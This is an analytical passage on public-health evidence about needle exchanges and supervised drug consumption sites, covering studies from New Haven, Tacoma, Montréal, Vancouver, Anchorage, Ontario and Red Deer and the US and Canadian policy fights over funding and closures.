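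The panel chose New Haven, Connecticut, and Tacoma, Washington, because researchers had studied both cities' exchanges from several angles and because the exchange was the main HIV measure for injectors in each city. These criteria don't depend on whether the results were favourable, but well-studied programmes may also be unusually well run. The panel therefore concluded only that "well-implemented" programmes can prevent HIV.

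| Condition | New Haven | Tacoma |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | From a van, November 1990 | From a folding table, August 1988 |
| Enough needles | 80,292 handed out by June 1993 | About 120,000 used syringes collected in 1990 |
| Enough users | About half of the city's injectors | An estimated 50–70% of injectors |
| Less risk-taking | No change in the share of syringes that someone other than the original recipient returned | Injections with borrowed or rented syringes fell from 56 to 30 a month per user |

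For the fifth condition, the panel used evidence from other cities. In San Francisco, people who visited the exchange more than 25 times in a year were less likely to report sharing needles than people who went less often or not at all.

### New Haven: testing the needles instead of the people

The New Haven staff put a code on every syringe and gave each client a false name so they could track needles without identifying anyone. A team at Yale University then tested a sample of the returned syringes for HIV, so it didn't have to rely on drug users' accounts of what they did or take their blood.

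Before the programme, 67.5% of needles collected on the street tested positive. The figure for needles returned in the first month was 63.9%, and within three months it had fallen to 40.6%. It then stayed fairly steady before rising to 48.5% at the end of 1991.

Edward Kaplan, who led the modelling, explained the fall by the time that needles spent in circulation. A stripped-down version of the idea needs only two quantities. Let c be the rate per day at which clean needles pick up HIV, and let T be the average number of days a needle circulates before staff replace it with a clean one. If f is the infected share, then clean needles become infected at the rate c(1 − f) and infected ones leave at the rate f/T. The share is steady when these are equal, which gives

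f = cT / (1 + cT).

A shorter T lowers f even if nobody changes how they inject. Kaplan estimated that needles circulated for an average of 23.5 days before the programme began. With 67.5% of needles infected, that makes c about 0.09. The average time fell to about 7 days in the programme's early months. The formula gives 38% for that time, close to the 40.6% that the Yale team measured. But by September 1991 needles were circulating for only about 3 days, for which the formula gives 21%, and the actual share never fell close to that. Clients could also hand in needles from outside the programme, which may explain part of the gap.

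Kaplan estimated from his full models that needle exchange reduced new HIV infections among clients by 33%, or by one to three infections a year for every 100 participants. Experts advising the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, thought 33% was too low because it ignored any reduction in needle sharing. The California reviewers thought the figure of one to three infections was probably too high because Kaplan had assumed too many infections without the programme. The panel treated the models as a good explanation of why exchange should work, but gave more weight to the syringe tests.

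The main rival explanation was that the clients had changed. White clients, who were less likely to have HIV, made up 17% of participants at the start and 38% seven months later. If the exchange had no effect, the infection rates of syringes from non-white clients (n) and white clients (w) would have stayed the same, and both of these equations would hold:

0.83n + 0.17w = 0.675

0.62n + 0.38w = 0.43

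Solving the equations gives n = 87% and w = −29%. Since w cannot be negative, the change in racial mix cannot explain the whole fall. The average age of new clients and their years of injecting also stayed about the same. Dropout is harder to rule out as an explanation. Up to 60% of participants left, and if people with HIV were more likely to leave, the remaining needles would have become cleaner even if the exchange had no effect.

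### Tacoma: hepatitis as a stand-in for HIV

HIV was too rare among people who injected drugs in Tacoma for a study to detect a change in its rate. Between 2% and 4% of people entering methadone treatment had the virus each year from 1988 to 1992. Researchers used hepatitis B and C as stand-ins because they also spread through shared needles and were far more common.

The county recorded 39 new hepatitis B cases among injectors in the second half of 1989 and only 9 in the second half of 1990. Cases from sexual contact stayed between 12 and 20 per half-year, which is evidence that the drop was not caused by a change in reporting or a vaccination drive. The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine panel said the decline came several months after the exchange opened. But by these counts, cases were still near their peak more than a year after it opened, so the timing fits an effect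 of the exchange less closely than the panel implied.

A case-control study provided a second line of evidence. Of 28 injectors with new hepatitis B, 75% had never used the exchange, compared with 26% of 38 uninfected controls. After adjustment for age, sex, race and years of injecting, people who had never used the exchange had 5.5 times the odds of hepatitis B infection (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 20.4). The corresponding figure for hepatitis C was 7.3.

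The controls came from a methadone programme and an HIV testing service. People who use such services might also be more likely to use a needle exchange, which would exaggerate the result. The researchers left out anyone whom the exchange had referred there, but 74% of the hepatitis B controls had still used it, slightly above the estimate for the whole city. If only 50% of uninfected injectors had in fact used the exchange, the unadjusted odds ratio would fall from 8.4 to 3, which is still large.

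Exchange users may also have underreported sharing needles to please interviewers, but that would not explain why there were fewer hepatitis infections. Naturally careful people may have chosen to use the exchange, but that would not explain a fall in infections across the whole county, and users reported plenty of risky injecting before they joined. The panel concluded that no single rival explanation could account for all the results. Several errors could still have occurred together, so this reasoning makes a false conclusion less likely but does not rule it out.

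### Montréal and Vancouver: higher HIV rates among attenders

As the panel was finishing, the Assistant Secretary for Health said publicly that unpublished studies had given him doubts about needle exchange. The panel reviewed the studies in an Institute of Medicine appendix. The most troubling came from Montréal, where Julie Bruneau and her colleagues had recruited 1,506 people who injected drugs. At enrolment, people who had recently used the exchange had 3.4 times the odds of having HIV as those who had not, or 2.7 times after adjustment. Of 910 people who were uninfected at enrolment and returned for testing, 77 later caught HIV. The odds of infection were 2.5 times as high for those who had been using the exchange when they enrolled.

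The panel suspected selection bias. The Montréal exchange was open from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. in a district known for prostitution, while a pharmacy one block away sold syringes day and night. Injectors with some money and a settled routine could buy needles there, so the exchange probably attracted people whose lives were already more dangerous.

If selection was responsible, people who attended the exchange should have been taking more risks in other ways. A separate study of Montréal prisoners found that those who had used the exchange were more likely to report income from prostitution and injecting with needles that an HIV-positive person had used. Adjusting for known risks should also have reduced the difference in infection. When Bruneau and her colleagues adjusted for drug habits, sharing partners and infected acquaintances, the link between attendance at enrolment and later infection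 was no longer statistically significant.

Another analysis of the same people fits less well. It compared where the 77 newly infected injectors and 279 controls had recently obtained needles. Even after adjustment, people who relied only on the exchange had 5.2 times the odds of infection of people who never used it, with a lower confidence limit of 1.9. People who combined the exchange with other sources had about 17 times the odds. If the exchange itself was spreading HIV, the people who relied only on it should have fared worst. But if the exchange was harmless and the adjustment had worked, they should not have done so much worse than non-users. The researchers had recorded most risks in only two or three categories, so large differences in risk could remain after adjustment. Still, even the lower limit has an E-value of about 3.2, so a hidden factor would have to be fairly strong to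 explain it.

A San Francisco study found that exchange users had about ten times the infection rate of non-users, but it recorded only nine infections, seven of them in exchange users. The panel estimated the date of each infection as the midpoint between the person's last negative test and first positive test. By that estimate, five of the seven exchange users were infected before they joined the exchange.

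In the mid-1990s, HIV spread rapidly among people who injected drugs in Vancouver, even though the city had one of the largest needle exchanges in North America. Martin Schechter and his colleagues reported in 1999 that about 12% of people who used the exchange at least weekly caught HIV within 15 months, compared with about 6% of the others. But the frequent users were younger, injected more cocaine and more often lacked stable housing. A model using such risk factors predicted 48 infections among them, and 47 occurred. Hardly anyone reported meeting a new needle-sharing partner at the exchange.

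Selection bias therefore best explains most of the excess, though some doubt remains about Montréal. But this does not show that these exchanges were preventing much HIV. People who inject cocaine may do so many times a day, and Montréal's limit of 15 needles a visit could have left them without enough. The same bias weakens favourable comparisons, such as Tacoma's, where 2% of exchange users and 7% of non-users had HIV. The New Haven syringe tests and Tacoma's countywide hepatitis counts are stronger evidence because neither compares people who chose to attend an exchange with people who did not.

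### What a randomised trial in Anchorage could answer

Researchers in Anchorage, Alaska, eventually ran a randomised trial. They assigned about 600 people who injected drugs either to a needle exchange or to training in how to buy syringes from pharmacies, so both groups had a legal source of clean needles. Public Citizen, whose Health Research Group had petitioned for the aspirin label, still called the trial unethical because it kept half the participants away from the exchange. In the results, published in 2003, the exchange group injected no more often than the pharmacy group.

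The trial addressed the second half of Congress's test better than any earlier study because it assigned people to the exchange at random. It could not address the first half, whether exchanges reduce HIV infections, because HIV was rare in Anchorage. If 1% of a pharmacy group of 300 caught HIV in a year, that would be three infections. Halving the risk would leave one or two in the exchange group, a difference that luck could easily produce.

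The trial also compared two ways of getting clean needles, so it did not test what happens when people have neither. Because participants lived in the same city, an exchange that took infected needles off the street could have protected the pharmacy group too. Researchers would have had to randomise whole cities to measure that effect.

### Accepting the science and withholding the money

The panel recommended in 1995 that the Surgeon General make the finding needed to lift the funding ban. Three years later the Clinton administration announced that needle exchanges reduced HIV and did not encourage drug use, but it kept the ban. California Healthline's *NEEDLE EXCHANGE I*, a digest of that week's press, reports that the health secretary, Donna Shalala, had wanted to let some programmes receive federal money, but President Clinton decided against it the night before the announcement.

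Shalala's public explanation was that successful programmes had strong local support, so communities should pay for their own. Clinton's advisers feared that Republicans would respond by stripping federal money from any group that gave out needles, even if it spent the money on something else. "We don't have the votes for this in an election year," an unnamed source told the New York Times. Opponents included Clinton's drug policy chief, Barry McCaffrey, and a Republican senator introduced a bill to make the ban permanent.

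Congress had written a test that looked scientific, but passing it was not enough to end the ban. Better studies could not have changed the 1998 decision, because officials had already accepted the findings. The ban lasted until 2015, apart from a break between 2009 and 2011.

The usual explanation is a clash between moral disapproval of drugs and scientific evidence. John Ashcroft, then a senator, asked in 1998 why the government did not simply hand out free heroin. *Federal funding for syringe exchange in the US* (2018) argues that this clash mattered less than the division of power between Washington and the states and the unequal effects of AIDS across regions and groups. The study draws on press coverage, archives and interviews with six researchers and activists, all from California, so it gives only a limited inside view of Congress.

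But its explanation does fit the sequence of events. The ban covered only federal funding, and by 1995 about 75 programmes in 55 American cities were running without that funding. Places with severe epidemics could act alone, which reduced the pressure on Congress, and members from places with few cases had little reason to take a political risk. Then in 2015 around 180 people were diagnosed with HIV in Scott County, Indiana, a rural county of about 24,000 people where injectors had been sharing needles. The state's governor, Mike Pence, who had opposed needle exchange, allowed one as an emergency measure. Congress soon loosened the national ban. The infections had reached communities that conservative politicians represented, though moral objections to drug use remained.

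### Later natural experiments

Political decisions made some useful comparisons possible. Congress had also stopped Washington DC from spending its own revenue on needle exchange, a restriction it lifted in late 2007. Monica Ruiz and her colleagues used an interrupted time series to estimate that, if the restriction had stayed, the city would have had 296 HIV diagnoses linked to injecting over the next two years, compared with the 176 it recorded. The difference was large, and the city had not timed the change to suit its own epidemic. But the city was also expanding HIV testing and other prevention work in those years, which may account for part of the difference.

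*Exploring Sexually Transmitted and Bloodborne Infection Rates in Florida After Implementation* compared Miami-Dade County, which opened a needle exchange, with counties that had none. HIV diagnoses in Miami-Dade fell relative to almost all of them, by about 17 per 100,000 people in the comparison with Bay County. Other sexually transmitted infections rose in Miami-Dade relative to several of the same counties, so a general move to safer sex is unlikely to have caused the fall in HIV. But injecting accounts for only about a tenth of HIV diagnoses nationally, so a fall of that size almost certainly had other causes besides the exchange.

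Scott County is harder to use as evidence because, although new HIV infections dropped after the exchange opened, health workers had introduced mass testing and HIV treatment at the same time. County commissioners voted in 2021 to close the programme. The R Street Institute's *Why States Should Think Twice Before Banning SSPs* (syringe services programmes, or needle exchanges) cites a model projecting that closure would raise new HIV cases to 60% above the expected level within five years. This projection depends on what the modellers assumed about the exchange's effect.

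### Do exchanges increase overdose deaths?

The strongest recent evidence of harm concerns overdoses, which the 1988 law did not mention. *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022) used difference-in-differences to compare changes in 79 counties that opened exchanges between 2009 and 2016 with changes in counties that had none. HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18%, although several of the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Deaths involving opioids rose by about 22%, or two to three more deaths per county each year. The increase was largest in rural counties and after the arrival of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid up to 50 times as potent as heroin.

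Packham suggested that exchanges make injecting cheaper and introduce users to one another, which may lead them to stronger drugs. All 105 versions of the analysis estimated an increase in opioid deaths, and the increase was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in 76 of them. Deaths from traffic accidents and alcohol did not rise, so the counties were not simply becoming more dangerous.

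Stacey McKenna, in *Study claiming SSPs increase overdoses overlooks nuances of real world drug environments*, argued that the causation might run the other way. Fentanyl reached different communities at different times, and local health workers may have opened exchanges because they expected it. This objection is serious because Packham's adjustments can account for a statewide change, but not for one that hit a single county just as its exchange opened. Similar death rates before the opening would not rule this out either, because fentanyl can arrive suddenly.

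McKenna also pointed out that the data omit exchanges that opened and later closed, which could leave only those in the worst-affected places. This omission matters less, since Packham could find only two closures. A better criticism is that the data do not record which exchanges gave out naloxone. Just over half did in a survey Packham cites, but by 2021 the share was above 90%, according to *State and Local Syringe Distribution Laws*. Even a correct estimate for 2009–2016 may therefore not describe exchanges today.

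The 1995 panel's method is useful here too. If exchanges cause overdoses by encouraging injecting, their clients should inject more often. Tacoma's clients reported 155 injections a month before joining and 152 afterwards, and the Anchorage trial found no increase. But both studies were done before fentanyl became widespread, when one extra or stronger dose was less likely to kill. To find out whether exchanges cause overdoses now, researchers would need to follow individual clients and record what they inject. County Health Rankings' *Syringe services programs*, which rates evidence for local governments, reasonably lists lower HIV infection as an expected benefit and fewer overdose deaths only as a possible one.

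### A new federal restriction

Congress loosened the ban in 2016, letting federal money pay for staff and premises but not for needles. That compromise lasted until July 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order telling the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the main federal funder of addiction services, to stop supporting harm reduction that "only" facilitates drug use. In its first letter to grantees, the agency ruled out buying syringes but, as the Network for Public Health Law noted, still allowed equipment for checking what drugs contain.

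SAMHSA's *Dear Colleague letter* (2026), sent in April, went further. It barred the use of any health department money to buy or distribute syringes, or to pay for test strips that let drug users detect fentanyl. Grantees may still buy naloxone, HIV and hepatitis tests, and kits for disposing of used needles. The letter says the policy reflects "common-sense public health strategies" and cites no study of whether exchanges increase drug use.

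Roll Call's *Syringe services in limbo under Trump, risking hepatitis C progress* (2026) found programmes unsure what they could still pay for. Some were looking for other money to pay the staff who hand out syringes, and Minnesota's health department told its programmes that it could not continue their funding while it waited for federal decisions. A group of senators objected that the restrictions defied what Congress had intended in 2016.

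Researchers at the University of Colorado Anschutz simulated five years of funding cuts of 11% to 80%. In their worst case, there were 39,600 additional deaths, including 15,600 from overdoses. The overdose figure assumes that exchanges save lives given the current drug supply, which Packham and McKenna dispute.

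## Supervised drug consumption sites: a pilot, its evaluation and its reversal

People who get clean needles from an exchange still inject elsewhere, often alone. At a supervised consumption site, staff watch people take drugs they have already bought and can give oxygen or naloxone if someone stops breathing. North America's first government-approved site, Insite, opened in September 2003 in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside, a very poor neighbourhood where about 4,700 people injected drugs, many of them in public.

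Staff and clients would otherwise have been breaking federal drug law, so the Canadian government exempted them for three years on condition that researchers rigorously evaluated the site. This is an example of pilot-and-evaluate, which allows a measure for a limited time or place on condition that somebody studies its effects before it continues. According to *Supervised injection facilities in Canada*, a local non-profit, the Portland Hotel Society, started the process by secretly building the site inside a boarded-up building and then announcing that it existed.

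### A random sample, but no random assignment

Milloy, Kerr and colleagues (2008), in *Estimated Drug Overdose Deaths Averted*, acknowledged that randomising people to full or restricted use of Insite would be the best way to measure its effect on overdoses, but ruled this out as unethical. A person in the restricted group might die from an overdose that a nurse at Insite could have reversed. Wood, Kerr and colleagues (2004), in *Methodology for evaluating Insite*, explained that the evaluators would not limit entry to people who agreed to take part in research, for a similar reason.

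The researchers followed a cohort of clients instead. A computer program picked times of day at random, and the researchers invited everyone using the site at those times to join. More than 1,000 people eventually joined. They gave blood samples, answered questionnaires and let the researchers link their answers to health records.

Random recruitment made the cohort resemble Insite's clients, although it probably overrepresented frequent visitors, since 18% of clients made at least 80% of the visits. It did not provide a control group, so the evaluators used an earlier cohort of Vancouver drug users for comparison, only some of whom used Insite. They knew that selection bias could distort this comparison, as it had when researchers compared users and non-users of the city's needle exchange.

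Health Canada, the federal health ministry, paid for the original evaluation through the regional health authority, which hired the British Columbia Centre for Excellence in HIV/AIDS to do it. Two of the centre's researchers, Thomas Kerr and Julio Montaner, were evaluating a service they had helped bring about. They had been urging the federal government to rethink drug control, and Vancouver Magazine credits those calls with helping to win approval for Insite.

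### One life a year, or a third of local deaths?

A committee of outside experts reviewed the research for the federal health minister in Health Canada's *Vancouver's INSITE Service and Other Supervised Injection Sites* (2008). Staff had intervened in more than 336 overdoses since 2006, and nobody had died at the site. The committee found no sign that crime, drug dealing or drug use had increased nearby. But Insite hosted less than 5% of the neighbourhood's injections, and a mathematical model estimated that it saved about one life a year. The committee warned that such models relied on limited local data, and that most findings about needle sharing came from clients' own accounts.

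Three years later, Marshall, Milloy and colleagues reported a much larger effect in the *Lancet* paper *Reduction in overdose mortality* (2011). They used coroners' records to locate every fatal overdose in Vancouver from 2001 to 2005, and compared the blocks within 500 metres of Insite with the rest of the city. Most of the site's daily users lived within that distance.

| | Before Insite | After Insite | Change in rate |
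|---|---|---|---|
| Within 500 metres | 56 deaths (253.8 per 100,000 a year) | 33 deaths (165.1) | −35% |
| Rest of Vancouver | 113 deaths (7.6 per 100,000 a year) | 88 deaths (6.9) | −9% |

We can compare this with the committee's figure by converting it into lives. If the death rate near Insite had fallen by only 9%, as it did elsewhere, about 46 people would have died there in the 27 months after the site opened. The actual number was 33, so there were 13 fewer deaths, or roughly six a year.

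Part of the gap between one life saved a year and six may be due to chance. The 35% fall in deaths near the site has a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 58%, which includes the fall of about 5% that would have come from saving one life a year. The result also depended on census estimates that the local population had grown by 14%. When Marshall and colleagues assumed no growth, the fall was 30% and no longer statistically significant, although it was still significant in a separate block-by-block test.

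The committee's figure is also narrower in scope than the *Lancet* comparison, since it covers only overdoses that staff treated inside Insite. The *Lancet* comparison covers every fatal overdose nearby, so it would include any benefit from clients injecting more safely at home or entering treatment, and the effects of any other changes in those blocks.

The modelled figure is very uncertain. Milloy and colleagues estimated lives saved by dividing the number of potentially fatal overdoses at Insite by the number of non-fatal overdoses per death in the neighbourhood. Insite had 453 potentially fatal overdoses in a little over four years. If 5% of local injectors had a non-fatal overdose each year, there were about 9 non-fatal overdoses per death, and Insite saved about 51 lives, or 12 a year. If 30% did, there were about 54 per death, and it saved about 8 lives, or 2 a year. Milloy and colleagues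 thought the committee's figure was too low because it used only the first 18 months of data and ignored the higher risks that Insite's clients took.

But the committee's point about coverage is hard to answer. If every injection were equally dangerous, supervising 5% of them could prevent at most 5% of deaths, which near Insite is about one a year. To prevent 13 of 46 deaths, or 28%, the supervised injections would have to be nearly six times as dangerous as average, or clients would have to inject much more safely elsewhere. Over a third of clients in the cohort had received training in safer injecting, so some change is plausible. The official count of drug-induced deaths in the Downtown Eastside also shows no lasting drop of a third. It was 32 in 2004, 37 in 2005 and 38 in 2006, compared with a median of about 38 from 1998 to 2006, though it includes suicides and covers a somewhat different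 area. Insite probably saved a few lives a year, and the 35% figure probably overstates its effect.

### The police crackdown

Marshall and colleagues wrote that they knew of no change in policing that could have confounded their results. Yet police had begun a large crackdown on the Downtown Eastside drug market on April 7, 2003, less than six months before Insite opened. Three of the five *Lancet* authors had helped write a study of the crackdown, *Displacement of Canada's largest public illicit drug market*, by Wood, Spittal and colleagues.

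A group of critics, including three Australian specialists, asked the *Lancet* to retract the paper. The Drug Prevention Network of Canada's *Lancet Letter Exposes Serious Errors in Vancouver Injection Room Study* (2012) sets out their case and summarises the researchers' reply, which was that the crackdown had started before Insite opened and had not lasted through 2005. The critics responded that the document the researchers cited showed the crackdown was still running in August 2004.

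If the critics are right about the dates, the crackdown covered at least 11 of the 27 months after the opening, compared with fewer than 6 of the 33 months before it. Police could then have lowered the local death count by driving drug users into other neighbourhoods. Deaths in the rest of the city fell from 113 to 88, but this is only weak evidence against displacement, because a wider decline could easily have hidden a dozen displaced deaths. The researchers should have described the crackdown in the paper so that readers could judge its effect.

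The critics also objected to the baseline. In ARPA Canada's *Study Debunks Vancouver Injection Site* (2011), they used yearly coroners' counts to argue that deaths had already fallen between 2001 and 2002. An unusually high death count in 2001 would have raised the "before" average and made the later years look better.

The University of British Columbia, where Kerr worked, asked Mark Wainberg, an AIDS researcher at McGill University, to review an earlier complaint from one of the groups involved. He found the allegations "without merit", according to UBC (2011). The university's announcement did not explain how he had dealt with the crackdown in his review.

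### Sydney's trial during a heroin shortage

Sydney opened a supervised injecting centre on a trial basis in 2001, two years before Insite. Its evaluators used a method like Milloy's and estimated that the centre prevented between four and nine deaths a year. But they found no change in local overdose deaths that they could attribute to the centre.

Heroin suddenly became scarce in Australia at about the time the centre opened. A shortage can cut deaths everywhere, which makes any additional fall near one building harder to detect. Sydney's null result is therefore weak evidence that the centre failed, but it does not support the 35% fall reported in Vancouver. Marshall and colleagues nevertheless called their findings consistent with the Australian analysis. *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality* (Gariépy, Prowse and colleagues, 2025) describes the same evaluation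 as finding no change in local deaths.

### Short extensions and a Supreme Court ruling

When Insite's exemption ran out in September 2006, Canada had a new Conservative government that was hostile to the site. The health authority asked for another three and a half years to finish the evaluation. The health minister, Tony Clement, extended the exemption only to the end of 2007 and said he needed more research on prevention, treatment and crime. Health Canada did not fund the rest of the planned evaluation, so the researchers found the money elsewhere. In October 2007 the government extended the exemption again, to June 2008, as KFF Health News reported.

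Some of the requests for research were reasonable. The 2008 committee pointed out that nobody had compared Insite with other ways of getting people into treatment, such as outreach or an improved needle exchange. But a study of HIV infection needs several years, which makes it hard to do at a service that may close in six months. POZ, a magazine about HIV, reported that the evaluators accused the government of interfering with their research and misrepresenting it. The original condition also required researchers to evaluate Insite but set no result it had to achieve, so the minister could always ask for another study.

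Insite's operator and some of its clients went to court and won in British Columbia in 2008, and again on appeal in January 2010. On September 30, 2011, the Supreme Court of Canada ordered the minister to extend the exemption. According to the Asper Centre, a constitutional law centre, the court found the minister's refusal arbitrary because the drug law exists to protect health and public safety, and exempting Insite served both. The court also found that denying people a life-saving service was grossly disproportionate to any benefit of a uniform drug policy.

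The disputed *Lancet* paper probably had little effect on this ruling, although critics have said it influenced the court. The law firm WeirFoulds notes that the court relied on the trial judge's findings of fact, which dated from 2008, three years before the paper appeared. The judges needed to know that Insite saved some lives and did no offsetting harm to public safety, but they didn't need a precise estimate of lives saved. The cautious 2008 committee had already reached much the same view of Insite's effects.

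Canadian courts made the minister justify closing a service that was already running, whereas Congress had put the burden of proof on supporters of needle exchanges and left officials free to ignore the evidence. But the Canadian ruling did not give other cities a right to open sites. The judges said it was not "an invitation for anyone who so chooses", and *Prospects for scaling-up supervised injection facilities in Canada* (2013) concluded that new sites would still depend heavily on how the minister interpreted the decision.

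### Why provincial studies might miss a local effect

Canada opened many more sites after 2016, as fentanyl spread and overdose deaths rose sharply. Gariépy and colleagues, most of them at the Public Health Agency of Canada, searched for studies of whether these sites reduced deaths in the wider population and found six, all Canadian.

| Where | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, by local health area | Similar areas without sites | No significant change |
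| Ontario, by public health unit | Weighted mixes of units without sites | No significant change overall, but fewer deaths in London and Thunder Bay |
| Ontario, by public health unit | None | Death rates steady in units with sites and rising in the others, a difference nobody tested |
| Four Alberta cities | None | About six fewer deaths a month in Edmonton, no clear change in the other three |
| Alberta as a whole | None | Fewer fentanyl deaths when more people visited sites |
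| Toronto neighbourhoods | None | 67% fewer deaths within 500 metres, 24% fewer beyond (not significant) |

Gariépy and colleagues rated the two studies with comparison groups as the most reliable, and neither found a significant province-wide effect. The Alberta-wide correlation is particularly weak evidence. Site visits there fell by 64% early in the pandemic while fentanyl deaths rose by 118%, but the pandemic could have caused both.

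The British Columbia estimate was too imprecise to show whether the sites reduced deaths. Panagiotoglou (2022), in *Evaluating the population-level effects of overdose prevention sites and supervised consumption sites*, estimated that the sites changed the trend in monthly deaths by −0.08 per 100,000 people each month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.09. Accumulated over a year, this implies a monthly death rate about 1 per 100,000 lower, with a range from 2.8 lower to 1.1 higher. Roughly 3.4 people per 100,000 were dying each month in the areas with sites, so the study could not rule out either a very large benefit or substantial harm. This rough calculation ignores any immediate jump when the sites opened. Panagiotoglou also excluded the Downtown Eastside, which had the most deaths, because no other area resembled it closely enough for comparison.

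Ambulance calls and emergency visits fell to 24% and 39% below their expected levels after a year. Some of that fall may not reflect fewer overdoses, because the data omitted any overdose that site staff reversed without calling for help.

Studies that measure deaths across a large region can miss a real local effect. In Vancouver before Insite, a third of fatal overdoses occurred within 500 metres of the future site. Even if Insite caused the whole 35% fall in that area, deaths across the city would have dropped by only about 12%. If just 5% of a region's deaths occurred near a site, the same local fall would reduce regional deaths by less than 2%. Some of the Ontario health units in these studies are very large, and the largest covers 266,291 square kilometres, more than the United Kingdom.

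Low coverage makes an effect on deaths even harder to detect. Sites in Ontario supervise less than 1% of the occasions on which people take drugs that could cause an overdose. Most fatal overdoses happen at home to people using alone, and many users now smoke their drugs, which few sites allow. In a health unit with 100 overdose deaths a year, chance alone will often move that number by 20 in either direction, so nobody would notice if a site saved one or two people.

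The sites' low coverage explains why a study might miss their benefit, but it also implies that the benefit to the province is small. A government could reasonably fund a site because it saves a few lives at an acceptable cost, but it would be unreasonable to expect a handful of sites to end an epidemic.

Studies of small areas avoid the problem of scale but can mislead in other ways. Cities tend to open sites where deaths have recently been highest, and an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one even without intervention. The Toronto study compared only two three-month periods, May to July of 2017 and of 2019. A 67% fall is also far larger than the supervised share of drug use could easily explain. In a correction, Gariépy, Prowse and colleagues (2026) added that the Toronto researchers had also mapped deaths after the openings and adjusted for neighbourhood characteristics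 and other health services. The mapping showed fewer deaths closer to the sites, a pattern that strengthened between 2018 and 2019, but the correction did not change the study's rating of high risk of bias.

### Ontario closes sites near schools

Closing a site gives researchers another chance to measure its effect. If the site was preventing deaths, deaths should rise after it closes, unless something else replaces it. An Ontario law passed in 2024 banned sites within 200 metres of a school or child care centre, and nine closed in March 2025.

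The rule could have produced an unusually good natural experiment. It closed sites based on their distance from places that serve children, which has little obvious connection with whether local overdoses were about to rise. Researchers could therefore use difference-in-differences to compare neighbourhoods that lost a site with neighbourhoods that kept one. But the period for comparison is now shorter, because in March 2026 the province told several of the remaining sites that it would stop funding them. The one in St. Catharines closed in June.

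The figures reported so far are simple before-and-after comparisons. The Pointer's *The closure of Niagara's safe consumption and treatment site causes immediate impacts* reports that ambulance calls for opioid poisoning rose from 604 in the first quarter of 2025 to 1,024 in the third, and that opioid deaths rose 19.4% after the closures, following a 38.7% fall the year before. These increases are worrying, but a change in the drug supply could also have caused them. The first test is whether calls rose more around the closed sites than around the open ones.

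Ontario's auditor general had already criticised the government in 2024 for changing its policy on the sites without proper planning, impact analysis or consultation. Much of the political argument was about crime. McGill University's *Do supervised consumption sites bring increased crime?* (2026) describes a study of police reports from within 400 metres of nine Toronto sites. Break-ins rose in some areas just after the sites opened, then declined, and the researchers found no long-term increase in any of the crimes they tracked. All nine sites had closed by the time the study was published.

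### Red Deer: eleven deaths and a changed city

Alberta's government announced in September 2024 that it would close the only site in Red Deer, and closed it on March 31, 2025. A year later, Nathaniel Day and colleagues published a study of the closure in the journal *Addiction*. They used health records to follow 381 clients of the Red Deer site and compared them with 300 clients of a site in Lethbridge that had stayed open.

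The most encouraging result was a rise in the use of methadone and similar medicines that reduce opioid cravings. The share of Red Deer clients receiving them each week rose from 9.9% before the announcement to 16.1% after the closure, while the Lethbridge share rose from 12.0% to 14.4%. Hospital admissions also rose in Red Deer relative to Lethbridge. The researchers found no significant change in deaths from any cause, emergency visits or ambulance calls for suspected overdoses.

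The result for deaths is almost uninformative because only 11 people died in total in the 26 weeks before and the 26 weeks after the closure. Even if all 11 had been Red Deer clients, the change would have been significant on a standard test only if at least 10 of them had died in the same 26-week period. If the closure had doubled the death rate, the most likely split would have been about 4 deaths before and 7 after, which often occurs by chance. The study also had little power for ambulance calls and could reliably detect only a near doubling (96%).

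The Ontario Drug Policy Research Network's *Critical Appraisal of "Healthcare utilization and mortality after overdose prevention site closure"* (2026) also points to services that Red Deer gained and Lethbridge did not. A mobile addiction clinic began working in the site's parking lot in December 2024, which may explain why more clients started treatment. A round-the-clock team began looking for overdoses in the surrounding streets the day after the closure. Any overdose the team reversed without an ambulance would probably be missing from the data.

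Lethbridge was a doubtful comparison for other reasons. The method requires outcomes in the two cities to have moved in parallel before the announcement, but ODPRN argued from the study's own graphs that hospital admissions and ambulance calls had not. The drug supply also changed more in Red Deer than in Lethbridge. Carfentanil, an extremely potent opioid, was found in 4% of Red Deer's drug deaths in 2024 and 36% in 2025, while in Lethbridge the share rose from zero to 6%. That would have made the closure look more harmful than it was, whereas the new street team would have made it look safer. These data don't show which distortion was larger.

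Ambulance crews across the city responded to 263 opioid emergencies in the nine months after the closure, compared with 124 in the same months of 2024, according to Red Deer Advocate's *Red Deer EMS calls for opioid responses rose drastically after OPS closed* (2026). The increase coincided with the arrival of carfentanil and there is no comparison city, which weakens the claim by opponents of the closure that it proves harm. The *Addiction* study could have detected few changes, but a rise this steep among the site's former clients might have been one of them, and the study did not detect one. This suggests that many of the additional emergencies involved other people, or that the street team was handling the clients' overdoses.

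Day and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits. According to CATIE, a Canadian source of information on HIV and hepatitis C, they wrote that the study lacked the power to detect smaller but meaningful changes, and that an observational design could not show that the closure caused the rise in treatment. City Journal, which published a commentary favourable to the closure, also noted the researchers' caution about the treatment result. Their research centre was less careful in public, announcing that the closure had "led to no increase in overdose deaths", although the paper did not report overdose deaths separately from other deaths.

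### Evaluators with a stake in the answer

That centre, the Canadian Centre of Recovery Excellence, is a provincial body that answers to Alberta's addiction minister, whose government closed the site. ODPRN reports that the minister appointed the study's two lead authors to their posts, and that Day had been paid to testify for Ontario in a lawsuit over that province's own site closures and did not disclose this in the paper.

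Supporters of the sites have interests too. Vancouver's evaluators had campaigned for the policy they were testing, and the health authority responsible for Insite helped fund the *Lancet* study, although the authors said funders had no role in it. One of the ODPRN critics, Ahmed Bayoumi, co-wrote the Toronto study that linked sites with fewer deaths.

None of this makes a finding wrong. Eleven deaths would be too few to draw a conclusion from, no matter who counted them. But readers have good reason to give more weight to results that an evaluator did not want or expect. The 2008 committee answered to a government that disliked Insite, yet it found that the site saved lives without increasing crime. Panagiotoglou began with the hypothesis that sites reduce deaths and reported no evidence that they did.

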